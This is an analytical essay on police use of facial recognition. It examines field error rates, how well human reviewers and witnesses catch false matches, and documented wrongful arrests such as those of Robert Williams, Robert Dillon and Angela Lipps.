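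Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance cameras quoted in Российская газета, says that a deployment depends on the place, the time of day, who is on the list and how likely those people are to be there. A force can therefore raise its share of correct alerts without changing the software, or lower it by moving a system that worked well in one place to another. In November 2026, Norwich police scanned over 7,000 people and had no alerts, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026). At the Metropolitan Police's rate, they could have expected about four alerts.

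In a five-month trial that ended in October 2026, Western Australia's police scanned 1,380,882 faces and had nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises figures from the Guardian. The police reported an error rate of 0.00065%, dividing the incorrect alerts by all the faces scanned, which gives a lower rate than dividing by the number of alerts. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated this. The division is correct, but the result is little help in judging how far an officer can trust an alert. The police also counted 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and ten people found for welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate alert, about 3% of the alerts were wrong. That is still a good result, but it is some 5,000 times the published rate.

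For someone who is on no watchlist and walks past a camera, the rate of false alerts per face is the risk of being wrongly flagged. An officer who is about to stop somebody because of an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong.

### The people the cameras missed

A police force can count its false alerts by checking the people it stops, but those checks don't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Measuring TPIR in the field requires knowing when listed people pass the camera, so testers usually put volunteers or actors on the list.

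Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested live facial recognition cameras for Essex Police in 2025 and published their findings in March 2026. They had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in use for a real operation, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At threshold 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The laboratory had measured 89% with the same company's software at the same threshold.

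The two tests used different cameras, streets, people and photographs, and possibly different versions of the software, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. But the Chelmsford test is the better guide to what Essex Police will miss, because it used the force's own equipment in one of its own towns. The system has produced 173 alerts since April. If it still finds only half the listed people, about 170 more walked past without triggering an alert.

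When the system misses people on the list, its remaining alerts also become slightly less reliable. In the example with 100,000 passers-by and a list of 1,800, a TPIR of 50.7% would produce about ten correct alerts instead of 18. The number of false alerts would not change, so the chance that an alert is correct would fall from 91% to 85%.

False alerts were extremely rare in the Cambridge test too. The system misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If everyone had been equally at risk, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Bland and Verrey thought chance alone was unlikely to explain the result, but six people are too few to show how large the difference in risk is.

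The system was also significantly more likely to identify listed people correctly if they were Black, and more likely to identify men than women. The laboratory had found a similar pattern, with a TPIR of 94% for Black men and 86% for White men, but called it statistically insignificant. The two results point the same way, although Essex Police present them as a difference between the studies. A pattern that could be due to chance in one small test becomes more credible when it appears again in another.

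Essex Police paused their deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. When they resumed, they kept the threshold at 55, though the Cambridge researchers had suggested lowering it to reduce the disparity. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains the decision by citing Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, who told the force that a threshold of 51 would identify 1.7% more of the listed people but increase false alarms by 0.23%, and that this was not necessarily worth it.

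These percentages make the gain look much larger than the increase in false alerts because they are shares of very different groups. The 0.23% matches the laboratory's results for a list of 180,000, so with 1,800 faces it would be about 0.0023%. If 20 of 100,000 passers-by are listed, the lower threshold would find one more listed person and produce about seven more false alerts across three such crowds. Taylor's caution therefore seems reasonable. He also advised against raising the threshold above 55, because the system would then miss more offenders who are a threat to the public.

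### Who was on the list, and what a correct alert led to

An alert counts as correct if the person on the street is the person in the watchlist photograph, even if that photograph should not have been on the list. Fussey and Murray found that London officers had to assemble each entry by hand from several databases, some of them out of date. The system sometimes flagged people for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, which would still count as a correct alert. Officers then arrested these people for a lesser offence that would probably not have put them on the list.

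The watchlist can also be very broad. In the London trials, "wanted" could mean wanted by a court or wanted by the police for questioning. Zoë Garbett, a London Assembly member who opposes the present use of the technology, writes in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that London's watchlists include children and that the arrests are mainly for theft, not violent crime. Some British lists have included children as young as 12, according to INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, which cites journalists at Liberty Investigates.

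Police forces take many watchlist pictures from custody records, so people the police have arrested before are more likely to be on a list. Fussey, Davies and Innes warned in 2021 that this directs attention to "the usual suspects", as Computer Weekly reports. Essex Police do not routinely record the demographic make-up of their lists. If a group makes up a larger share of alerts than of passers-by, the published figures cannot show whether the cause is the software or the choice of names.

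Many correct alerts do not end in an arrest. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from 2,067 true alerts, or fewer than one for every two. In the 16 Essex deployments, officers made 118 correct interventions, which led to 44 arrests and 49 "other disposals". If no one appears under both headings, the other 25 people were correctly identified, stopped and then let go. Some of these stops may have been useful, for instance to check that a sex offender was obeying a court order, but the published totals do not include the reasons.

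They also do not show whether the cameras reduced crime. Big Brother Watch says a Cambridge study found no noticeable effect in Essex during or after deployments. South Wales Police ran 69 operational trials between 2017 and 2020, and Cardiff University evaluators were "unable to quantify" any effect on crime prevention, according to Computer Weekly. Corsight, citing police data, says Essex officers could not have made the 143 interventions since April with their former methods. That is plausible, since few officers could memorise 2,000 faces. But some of the people they stopped would have come to police attention anyway, and nobody has published an estimate of how many.

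## How well people catch the software's false matches

When critics point to the error rates, agencies usually answer that a person checks every match. The Home Office gave this answer about the Police National Database. In the United States, the Major Cities Chiefs Association calls human review "arguably the most important" step in a face recognition search, in guidance quoted by Merino and colleagues. Whether this is a good answer depends on how many false matches the reviewers catch.

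### Two checks that fail together

For an innocent person to get past both checks, the software has to report a false match and the reviewer has to accept it:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{software wrong}) \times P(\text{person accepts} \mid \text{software wrong})$$

The last term is the reviewer's error rate on the pairs the software got wrong. It can be far higher than the reviewer's error rate on strangers in general.

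Strangers whom the software wrongly matches tend to be harder for a reviewer to tell apart than strangers picked at random, because the software has already discarded the pairs that look obviously different. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, and a reviewer would wrongly accept one random pair in 1,000. If these mistakes were independent, both checks would fail together once in 100 million comparisons. If the reviewer instead accepts a fifth of the software's false matches, both checks fail together once in 500,000 comparisons, which is 200 times as often.

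Despite this selection effect, review may help because people and software don't judge faces in exactly the same way. Edakoth and colleagues note that people can use scars, marks and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. Experiments are needed to measure how much a reviewer adds.

People can correct the software's misses more easily than its false matches. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, point out that software often misses someone for a reason that a person can see, such as a face mask or an injury. A false match is more likely to involve two people who look alike. The researchers expected that strictly configured software would make few false matches, but that people would find them much harder to detect. Two of the researchers later tested this prediction with Edakoth.

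### 801 reviewers and the most convincing false matches

Edakoth and colleagues ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style pictures of about 2,100 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands. After removing twins, the team took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band.

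The 801 reviewers were volunteers without training in comparing faces. Each saw nine false matches from one algorithm and three pairs that showed the same person. They had no time limit and did not know the software's result. They answered on a seven-point scale, and the team counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

| Band of false match rates | False matches that reviewers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
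|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, whatever their general inclination to answer "same". If $A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of same-person pairs they accept and $A_{\text{diff}}$ the share of different-person pairs they accept, then

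$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{same}}) - \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{diff}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. People who accept both kinds equally often have a d′ of 0. The reviewers accepted 67% of the same-person pairs, which corresponds to 0.44, and 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band, which corresponds to −1.37. The difference is 1.81.

So people with no training caught about 80% of the false matches even in the strictest band, and these were the highest-scoring pairs in it. This is a good result for human review. (In their discussion, Edakoth and colleagues write that detection rates fell by more than half. In fact, the share of false matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled, while the share they detected fell from about 91% to 79%.)

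The reviewers also failed to accept a third of the pairs that showed the same person. These were the lowest-scoring true matches, and the reviewers may have learned to lean towards "different" because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people. Still, the result shows that a reviewer can also discard a correct lead.

Police reviewers usually have a harder task than the participants in the experiment, who compared only two faces at a time in sharp, well-lit pictures. Large galleries also require thresholds stricter than one in a million, and the experiment's collection was too small to provide false matches at those thresholds. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse on such matches.

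### A stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors

One could conclude from the table that police should loosen the threshold, because reviewers do better with the false matches it lets through. This would be a mistake. The next table follows a million comparisons of different people through both checks:

| False match rate at the threshold | False matches sent to the reviewer | False matches the reviewer accepts | Share accepted |
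|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 89 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3 | 29% |

At the loosest threshold, 900 of the 1,000 false matches fall in the first band, 90 in the second and nine in the third. The remaining match scores higher than anything the volunteers saw. The table applies the measured acceptance rates to the three bands and is based on the pessimistic assumption that the reviewer always accepts the remaining match.

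Making the software's threshold a hundred times stricter cuts the false matches that get past both the software and the reviewer to about a thirtieth. The reviewer catches a smaller share of false matches at the stricter threshold, but sees far fewer of them. An agency that boasts that its reviewers reject 90% of false matches may therefore simply have set a loose threshold.

The stricter setting caused few missed matches with these sharp pictures, since none of the algorithms rejected more than about 1% of same-person pairs at any of the thresholds.

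When an investigative search is for someone who is not in the gallery, the first term of the formula is 100%, so the reviewer is the only check against a false match.

### Equally accurate programs, differently convincing mistakes

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but some made more convincing mistakes than others. Reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches in the strictest band from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth (calculated from the published sensitivity figures). Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider this difference, which current standards for testing biometric systems do not measure.

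The idea is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these algorithms is weak. About 200 people reviewed each algorithm's mistakes, but they all saw the same three pairs per band. One very close look-alike could account for much of an algorithm's bad result, and another three pairs might produce a different ranking. To rank the algorithms reliably, a buyer would need a test with many more pairs.

### Picking a face from a list

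Reviewers do much worse when they have to choose from a candidate list. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). They used Cognitec software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs and gave people the eight most similar faces. Half the lists included the right person, usually in a photograph taken several years earlier. In the second experiment, participants had 18 seconds for each list.

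| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Guessing among nine possible answers (eight faces or "not there") would score about 11%, so everybody did better than that. But a person who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport staff, and would never have named an innocent person. (Such a person would never have caught a passport fraudster either.)

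The lists without the right person matter most for wrongful arrests. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, report that White and colleagues' participants correctly rejected only 45% of these lists. They picked a wrong person from the other 55%.

White and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the selection effect. Software that searches a million faces finds better look-alikes than a researcher with a small collection. In an older experiment, people made errors on about 30% of ten-face line-ups that researchers had put together themselves from pictures taken on the same day. Ageing can explain why people overlook the right person in an old photograph, but not why they so often choose someone from a list that doesn't include the right person.

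White and colleagues found no relationship between passport officers' accuracy and their length of service, and individual officers scored from 20% to 85%. A year earlier, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had asked officers to compare people in front of them with photographs on identity cards. The officers accepted 14% of the cards that showed somebody else. Some officers in that study were also very accurate, so an agency would probably gain more by testing its reviewers and choosing the best than by choosing them by length of service.

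The specialist examiners' advantage is encouraging because they named the wrong person much less often than everyone else, while overlooking the right person about as often. Only seven examiners took part, but the larger study by Phillips and colleagues also found that examiners did better. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, reports an advantage for examiners and professional teams even when masks cover part of the face. Trained examiners would therefore probably catch more than 80% of the false matches that Edakoth and colleagues showed to volunteers, though nobody has yet given them that test.

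Many people who run searches are not examiners. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite these figures and add that training has shown only small and inconsistent benefits. The examiners' results therefore do not mean that a short course would bring a detective up to an examiner's level.

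Longer lists make reviewers less accurate. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that with lists of 100 faces, both novices and experienced reviewers chose more wrong faces, found the right person less often and were less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people who did not find a match quickly tended to guess. The lists in the Robert Williams case had more than 200 faces.

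Better software also produces candidate lists that are harder to judge. Clothier, Michalski and colleagues (2024) compared lists from older and newer algorithms. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, people using the newer algorithms' lists were less likely to find the right person and less likely to notice when that person was absent. The newer algorithm may still be the better choice when the person is in the gallery, because it puts the right face on the list more often. When the person is absent, it only gives the reviewer more convincing false matches.

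Poor pictures also make the human check less reliable. Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of faces that an algorithm had selected for difficulty. Each pair had one clear picture and one that the researchers had shrunk. With 30 pixels between the eyes, participants correctly rejected 68% of the pairs that showed different people. With ten pixels they rejected 57%, and with five only 43%. They did not accept all the rest, because "unsure" also counted as a wrong answer. But their average certainty on the different-person pairs fell only from 79% to 72%. A supervisor who relied on the reviewers' confidence would hardly notice the drop in accuracy.

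### Seeing the software's answer first

Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers did not know the software's result, whereas a police reviewer usually does, because the software selected the face on the screen.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, labelled pairs of faces "same", "different" or "unresolved" and told participants that the labels came from a face recognition system. Participants were more accurate when the label was right than when it was wrong or "unresolved". Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels had drawn attention away from the faces.

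In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate twelve pairs of faces on a seven-point scale. Some saw no labels, and others saw labels that they believed came from a computer or from another person. The labels moved the ratings by a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person". Volunteers who saw labels could still tell matching and non-matching pairs apart as well as those who didn't, but after reading "same person" they needed less resemblance to agree. Labels from a supposed human had the same effect, although the volunteers said they trusted computers more.

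The labels in these two experiments were wrong far more often than good software is. Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with more realistic help, in which a simulated system copied a real algorithm's decisions and was usually over 90% accurate. People did considerably better with its help than without it, but never as well as the system alone, because they overruled many of its correct answers and let many of its mistakes stand. In one experiment, the system made mistakes only on easy pairs, which people had judged with over 89% accuracy unaided, yet participants still often failed to correct it.

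On this evidence, adding a reviewer to good software can reduce overall accuracy. The reviewer can still be useful to the police, because overall accuracy treats a lost lead and a false match as equally bad. A reviewer who rejects two correct matches for every false one lowers the score but may still prevent a wrongful arrest. The experiments contradict the idea that a person will reliably notice when the software is wrong. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) likewise reports that people use the software's help very inefficiently. Mueller (2024) found in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* that this help can be valuable when mismatches are rare and people tend to overlook them, though here too it could bias their decisions.

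Phillips and colleagues averaged examiners' ratings with the software's, which avoids this bias because the examiners rate the faces without seeing the software's score.

The screen may also show information that has nothing to do with the face. Stewart and Kukucka gave 149 people two simulated searches, each with a picture of a criminal and three candidates, none of whom was the criminal. In one search, the candidates had randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the criminal, but the scores did not affect whom they chose. In the other search, the candidates had randomly assigned biographical details. Of the participants who chose somebody, 51% picked the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison at the time of the crime and 23% the man who had served in the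 Coast Guard.

The comparison between scores and biographies is uncertain because the first search showed only White faces and the second only Black faces. Most participants were White, and people generally find it harder to tell apart faces of another race, which may have made them rely more on the biographies. Still, three-quarters of participants in the first search and 57% in the second accused an innocent man. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and criminal records until the reviewer has recorded a decision, shuffling the candidates, and having a second person review the match without knowing the first reviewer's answer.

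### Witnesses and look-alikes

Police sometimes put the software's candidate in a photo line-up and ask a witness to identify the culprit. The software chose the candidate because he resembles a picture of the culprit, so he will probably resemble the witness's memory of the culprit too. The witness's identification is therefore not fully independent of the software's match, even though the witness has not seen the search results.

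Argueta and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. They first studied a photograph of a "suspect" and then had to pick four other pictures of him from a set of eight. After a one-minute break, they saw six line-up photographs one at a time and answered yes or no to each. Some line-ups contained the suspect. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five faces, called fillers, stayed the same.

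| Line-up contained | Line-ups | Chose the suspect or his look-alike | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 102 | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 208 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 208 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 images | 104 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

One witness in five picked the look-alike when it came from the largest gallery. Police know that the fillers in a lineup are innocent, so picking one does not lead to an arrest, but picking the look-alike seems to confirm the software's false match.

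A witness's choice was weaker evidence with the larger gallery. With the gallery of 500, witnesses were 6.7 times as likely to choose the suspect when he was in the line-up as to choose his look-alike when he was not. With the gallery of 24,000, they were only 2.7 times as likely. This likelihood ratio is the factor by which an identification multiplies the odds of guilt, and 2.7 is weak support for an arrest.

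The figures from Argueta and colleagues only partly support their further conclusion that larger galleries made witnesses more confident in their mistakes. On a scale of one to ten, witnesses who chose somebody had an average confidence of 5.8 with the gallery of 500, 5.4 with 5,000 and 6.2 with 24,000. The difference between the two larger galleries was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the difference between the largest and the smallest was not (p = 0.205). With six comparisons between the four kinds of line-up, a single p-value of 0.012 is not strong evidence. The averages also include witnesses who chose fillers, so they do not measure confidence in the look-alike alone. Confidence was highest, at 7.5, when the real suspect was in the line-up, so it was still somewhat informative.

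The increase in false identifications is better supported, but it comes from a small experiment. The experiment used only eight suspects, all Black men, and the line-ups with the largest gallery used a partly different set of suspects and only 104 trials. One or two exceptional look-alikes could account for much of the increase. The witnesses were students who had studied a clear photograph for up to five minutes, whereas a shop worker may see a thief for a few seconds. Real galleries are also far larger, which would probably strengthen the effect, though nobody has measured by how much.

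Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up unless other evidence also supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime. Phone records or a fingerprint would qualify, and neither depends on what the suspect looks like.

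## How false matches led to wrongful arrests

American police need probable cause to arrest somebody, which means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. To get a warrant, an officer sets out those grounds in a sworn statement to a judge. Police policies generally treat a face recognition result as a lead that needs other evidence to support it. In the cases that follow, officers either had no such evidence or relied on a witness who thought the wrongly matched person looked like the culprit. Many details come from lawsuits and give only one side's account.

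### Robert Williams and the ninth of 243 faces

A Michigan State Police examiner ran a face recognition search for a Detroit shoplifter and chose the ninth of 243 candidates, as Argueta and colleagues report. It was Robert Williams's expired licence photograph. Detroit police put Williams in a photo line-up, and a witness picked him. Officers arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours, according to the *First Amended Complaint* in Robert Dillon's lawsuit, which also describes earlier wrongful arrests.

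The software returned a list of look-alikes, as designed. The right person may well be ranked ninth, so choosing the ninth candidate was not in itself a mistake. But people often pick an innocent person from much shorter lists, and Detroit police treated the examiner's pick as if it were an identification.

### Porcha Woodruff and an old licence photograph

Three years later, Detroit police followed the same steps after a carjacking. They searched with video from a petrol station, and the software returned an old booking photograph of Porcha Woodruff. For the line-up, they used a different photograph from an old driving licence, although a newer licence photograph existed. The victim picked her, and police arrested her in February 2023. Argueta and colleagues note that she was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime and that the victim's description did not mention a pregnancy. The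 criminal case against her was later dismissed.

The order of events is undisputed, since the county prosecutor's office gave the same account (Fortune, 2023). Showing the victim a different photograph from the one the software had selected gave little protection, because both pictures showed the same woman, and the resemblance that caused the false match could also mislead the victim. The woman's pregnancy should have made the officers hesitate, because the victim would probably have mentioned that the suspect was pregnant.

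Woodruff sued the detective. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, supported her in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), but Judge Judith Levy ruled against her in 2025. According to Michigan Public (2025), Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, and Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal. An innocent person can lose such a case because American police are liable for a false arrest only if they lacked probable cause, as Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* explains.

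### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Dillon's complaint of July 2026 gives the fullest account of any of these arrests. It quotes police notes and the warrant, so the sequence of events is fairly well supported, but its claims about what the officers knew and intended are still allegations.

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The photographs were low-resolution, and the man's face was turned away and partly in shadow. According to the complaint, the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent other agencies these photographs instead of the video, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used them as the probe for a face recognition search.

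The sergeant reported a 93% match to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The 93% is a similarity score, not a probability. Dillon alleges that the sergeant did not mention how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored, and nothing indicates that O'Connell asked. Dillon's score may have been far above the other candidates' scores or almost the same.

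When O'Connell telephoned Dillon, Dillon denied everything and said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon remembers O'Connell answering, "I'm convinced it's you." In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, but nobody showed them to the girl. The manager wrote that she was completely sure about Dillon's photograph. She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she had seen him several times before and called him a regular customer.

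The manager's familiarity with the man is a reason to take her seriously, because people recognise familiar faces much better than strangers' faces. It is also a strong reason to doubt that he was Dillon, since few people regularly eat at a McDonald's 300 miles from home.

O'Connell also had an analyst check licence plate cameras, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. He could have come in another car, so this doesn't prove he was elsewhere, but it was one of the few pieces of evidence in the file that didn't depend on recognising a face.

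The file then shows no work on the case for six months. When O'Connell applied for a warrant at the end of July 2024, he cited the 93% match and the line-up. According to the complaint, he left out the licence plate results, the manager's remark about a regular customer, the distance to Dillon's home, Dillon's denial and the poor quality of the probe. He described the man the manager picked as "the same subject" the software had identified, which made it sound as though two separate methods had identified Dillon.

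A judge signed the warrant on 1 August, and a deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest (the complaint incorrectly gives 69).

Jacksonville Beach police responded that only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to seek a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant had run the search, said he would probably throw out anyone who brought him a face recognition match as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which operates Florida's statewide face recognition system, said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to treat the result as probable cause. Everyone involved apparently knew that a match was not probable cause, but Dillon argues that the police department's policy required officers to make their own identification without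 specifying what evidence would be enough, so an officer could think a line-up satisfied it.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake card

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, searched Clearview's collection of internet photographs for the face on a fake card. The search led to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

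West Fargo police gave her name to Fargo police. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures of the thief herself.

A fake card doesn't have to show the person using it. If the thief had put a real photograph of Lipps on the card, the software's match would have been correct and Lipps would still have been innocent, so better software could not have prevented the mistake.

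The two police departments responded differently to the same lead. West Fargo told MPR News that it did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Fargo sent its case to prosecutors, and a judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, initially said that detectives had also taken steps independent of AI, but it is unclear what evidence these produced, according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. He later conceded that detectives had overlooked some steps but said he had found no sign of malice, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026).

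News reports give Lipps's time in jail as five months, nearly six months or six months. Sottile dates the arrest to 14 July and the release to 24 December, which makes 163 days. According to TechSpot, Lipps spent the first 108 in a Tennessee jail, which leaves 55 in North Dakota.

The Fargo warrant led to Lipps's arrest, but it may not explain all of her time in custody. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps acknowledges in her lawsuit that Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. FindLaw attributes the delay to her fight against extradition. Fargo police say they cannot tell which reason caused the delay. Her lawyers have seen an email that notified North Dakota officials of the arrest on the day it happened.

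In North Dakota, Lipps could not pay a $100,000 bond. The charges were dismissed after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog. Prosecutors can bring the charges again, and in March 2026 Fargo police said the investigation was still open.

Lipps sued Fargo and its detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that Heck knew she did not look like the woman in the surveillance footage and did not disclose that the match came from the fake card. Those claims are unproven, but the city has admitted the mix-up over the pictures. Its interim police chief told A&E that the first investigation "could have been more complete".

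### Alvi Choudhury, arrested 100 miles from the crime

Until November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database. The association of elected police commissioners attributed this to luck. A few months later, a solicitor who is suing the police gave a detailed account of one such arrest (Gould, in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*).

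Thames Valley Police had a security camera still of a burglar in Milton Keynes. A database search matched it to a custody photograph of Alvi Choudhury, who lived about 100 miles away in Southampton and had no convictions. His photograph was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, and it was more than four years old. Hampshire Police arrested him at Thames Valley's request. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed he was not the man in the still, and police released him after almost ten hours.

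If the difference was that obvious, a recent photograph of Choudhury would probably have shown it before anyone arrested him. Choudhury thinks the investigating officer noticed "a brown person with curly hair" and looked no further. Gould also points to the software's high false positive rate for Asian men, but we cannot tell from a single arrest whether that was the cause.

His case also shows how one wrongful arrest can lead to another, because anyone whose photo stays in a gallery can be falsely matched in later searches. Dillon believes his pictures are still in the database too. According to his complaint, a deputy in his own county had already used face recognition to name him as a suspect in a bar altercation in April 2023.

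### Fifteen known arrests, or sixteen

In *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026. Two months earlier, Yu and Wessler, also of the ACLU, had listed 14. The added case was that of Jalil Richardson of North Carolina. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search in Dillon's case, had accused Richardson of a car theft in Florida. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

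The list was already incomplete because it has no case from Kentucky, where police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after a match that he says was false. Adding his case brings the total to at least sixteen.

Most of the people on the list are Black, according to Yu and Wessler, who do not give an exact breakdown. Fortune (2023) reported that at least five Black people had sued over such arrests by September 2023. Later cases include White people, among them Kimberlee Williams. The racial imbalance could arise because the software has higher false match rates for Black people, because police search more often for Black suspects, or because Black people are overrepresented in the galleries. Sixteen cases are too few to distinguish between these causes.

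Wrongful arrests can also take years to become public. The complaint and the ACLU's list give these dates and periods, with Lipps's time in jail calculated from Sottile's dates:

| Person | Arrested | Time in custody | Months until public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | February 2019 | 10 days | 22 |
| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | 3 days | 12 |
| Robert Williams | January 2020 | about 30 hours | 5 |
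| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | 6 months | 58 |
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | 163 days | 8 |

The median delay from arrest to public disclosure was between nine and ten months in the twelve cases for which the complaint gives both dates. Other arrests from 2025 and 2026 have therefore probably not become public yet.

The cases show that a written policy is not enough to prevent these arrests. In more than half of the fifteen, a witness picked the software's candidate from a line-up. (Argueta and colleagues name nine such cases, but they include Alonzo Sawyer's, in which the complaint says an officer made the identification.) In others, an officer only compared two pictures.

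Evidence against the match was often easy to find. Yu and Wessler mention that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect, and that Michael Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

Such obvious contradictions may be less typical than the list suggests. Someone with tattooed arms or an alibi 1,000 miles away can prove that the police have the wrong person. This is much harder for a person of ordinary build who lives near the crime and was home alone, so their case is less likely to end up on a list of known errors.

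### Why the cases give no error rate

To know how often these searches lead to wrongful arrests, one would need

$$\text{wrongful arrest rate} = \frac{\text{known wrongful arrests} + \text{undiscovered ones}}{\text{all arrests that followed a search}}$$

The rate of wrongful arrests after face recognition searches in the United States is unknown, because nobody has counted all the arrests and the count of wrongful ones is incomplete. If police have made 16,000 such arrests and the sixteen known wrongful arrests are the only ones, the rate is 0.1%. If the total is the same but only one wrongful arrest in ten has been discovered, the rate is 1%. If there were 160,000 arrests and no undiscovered errors, it is 0.01%.

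The number of undiscovered errors is especially hard to estimate because the people arrested may never learn that police used the software. In Kimberlee Williams's case, for example, a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. A single unexplained search had made her look like a repeat offender. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

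Some cases are also impossible to classify. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives used a poor photograph and a low-confidence match to arrest Willie Allen Lynch for selling fifty dollars' worth of crack cocaine. Lynch, who is not among the ACLU's fifteen cases, maintained that the match was false but could not obtain the records he needed to challenge it.

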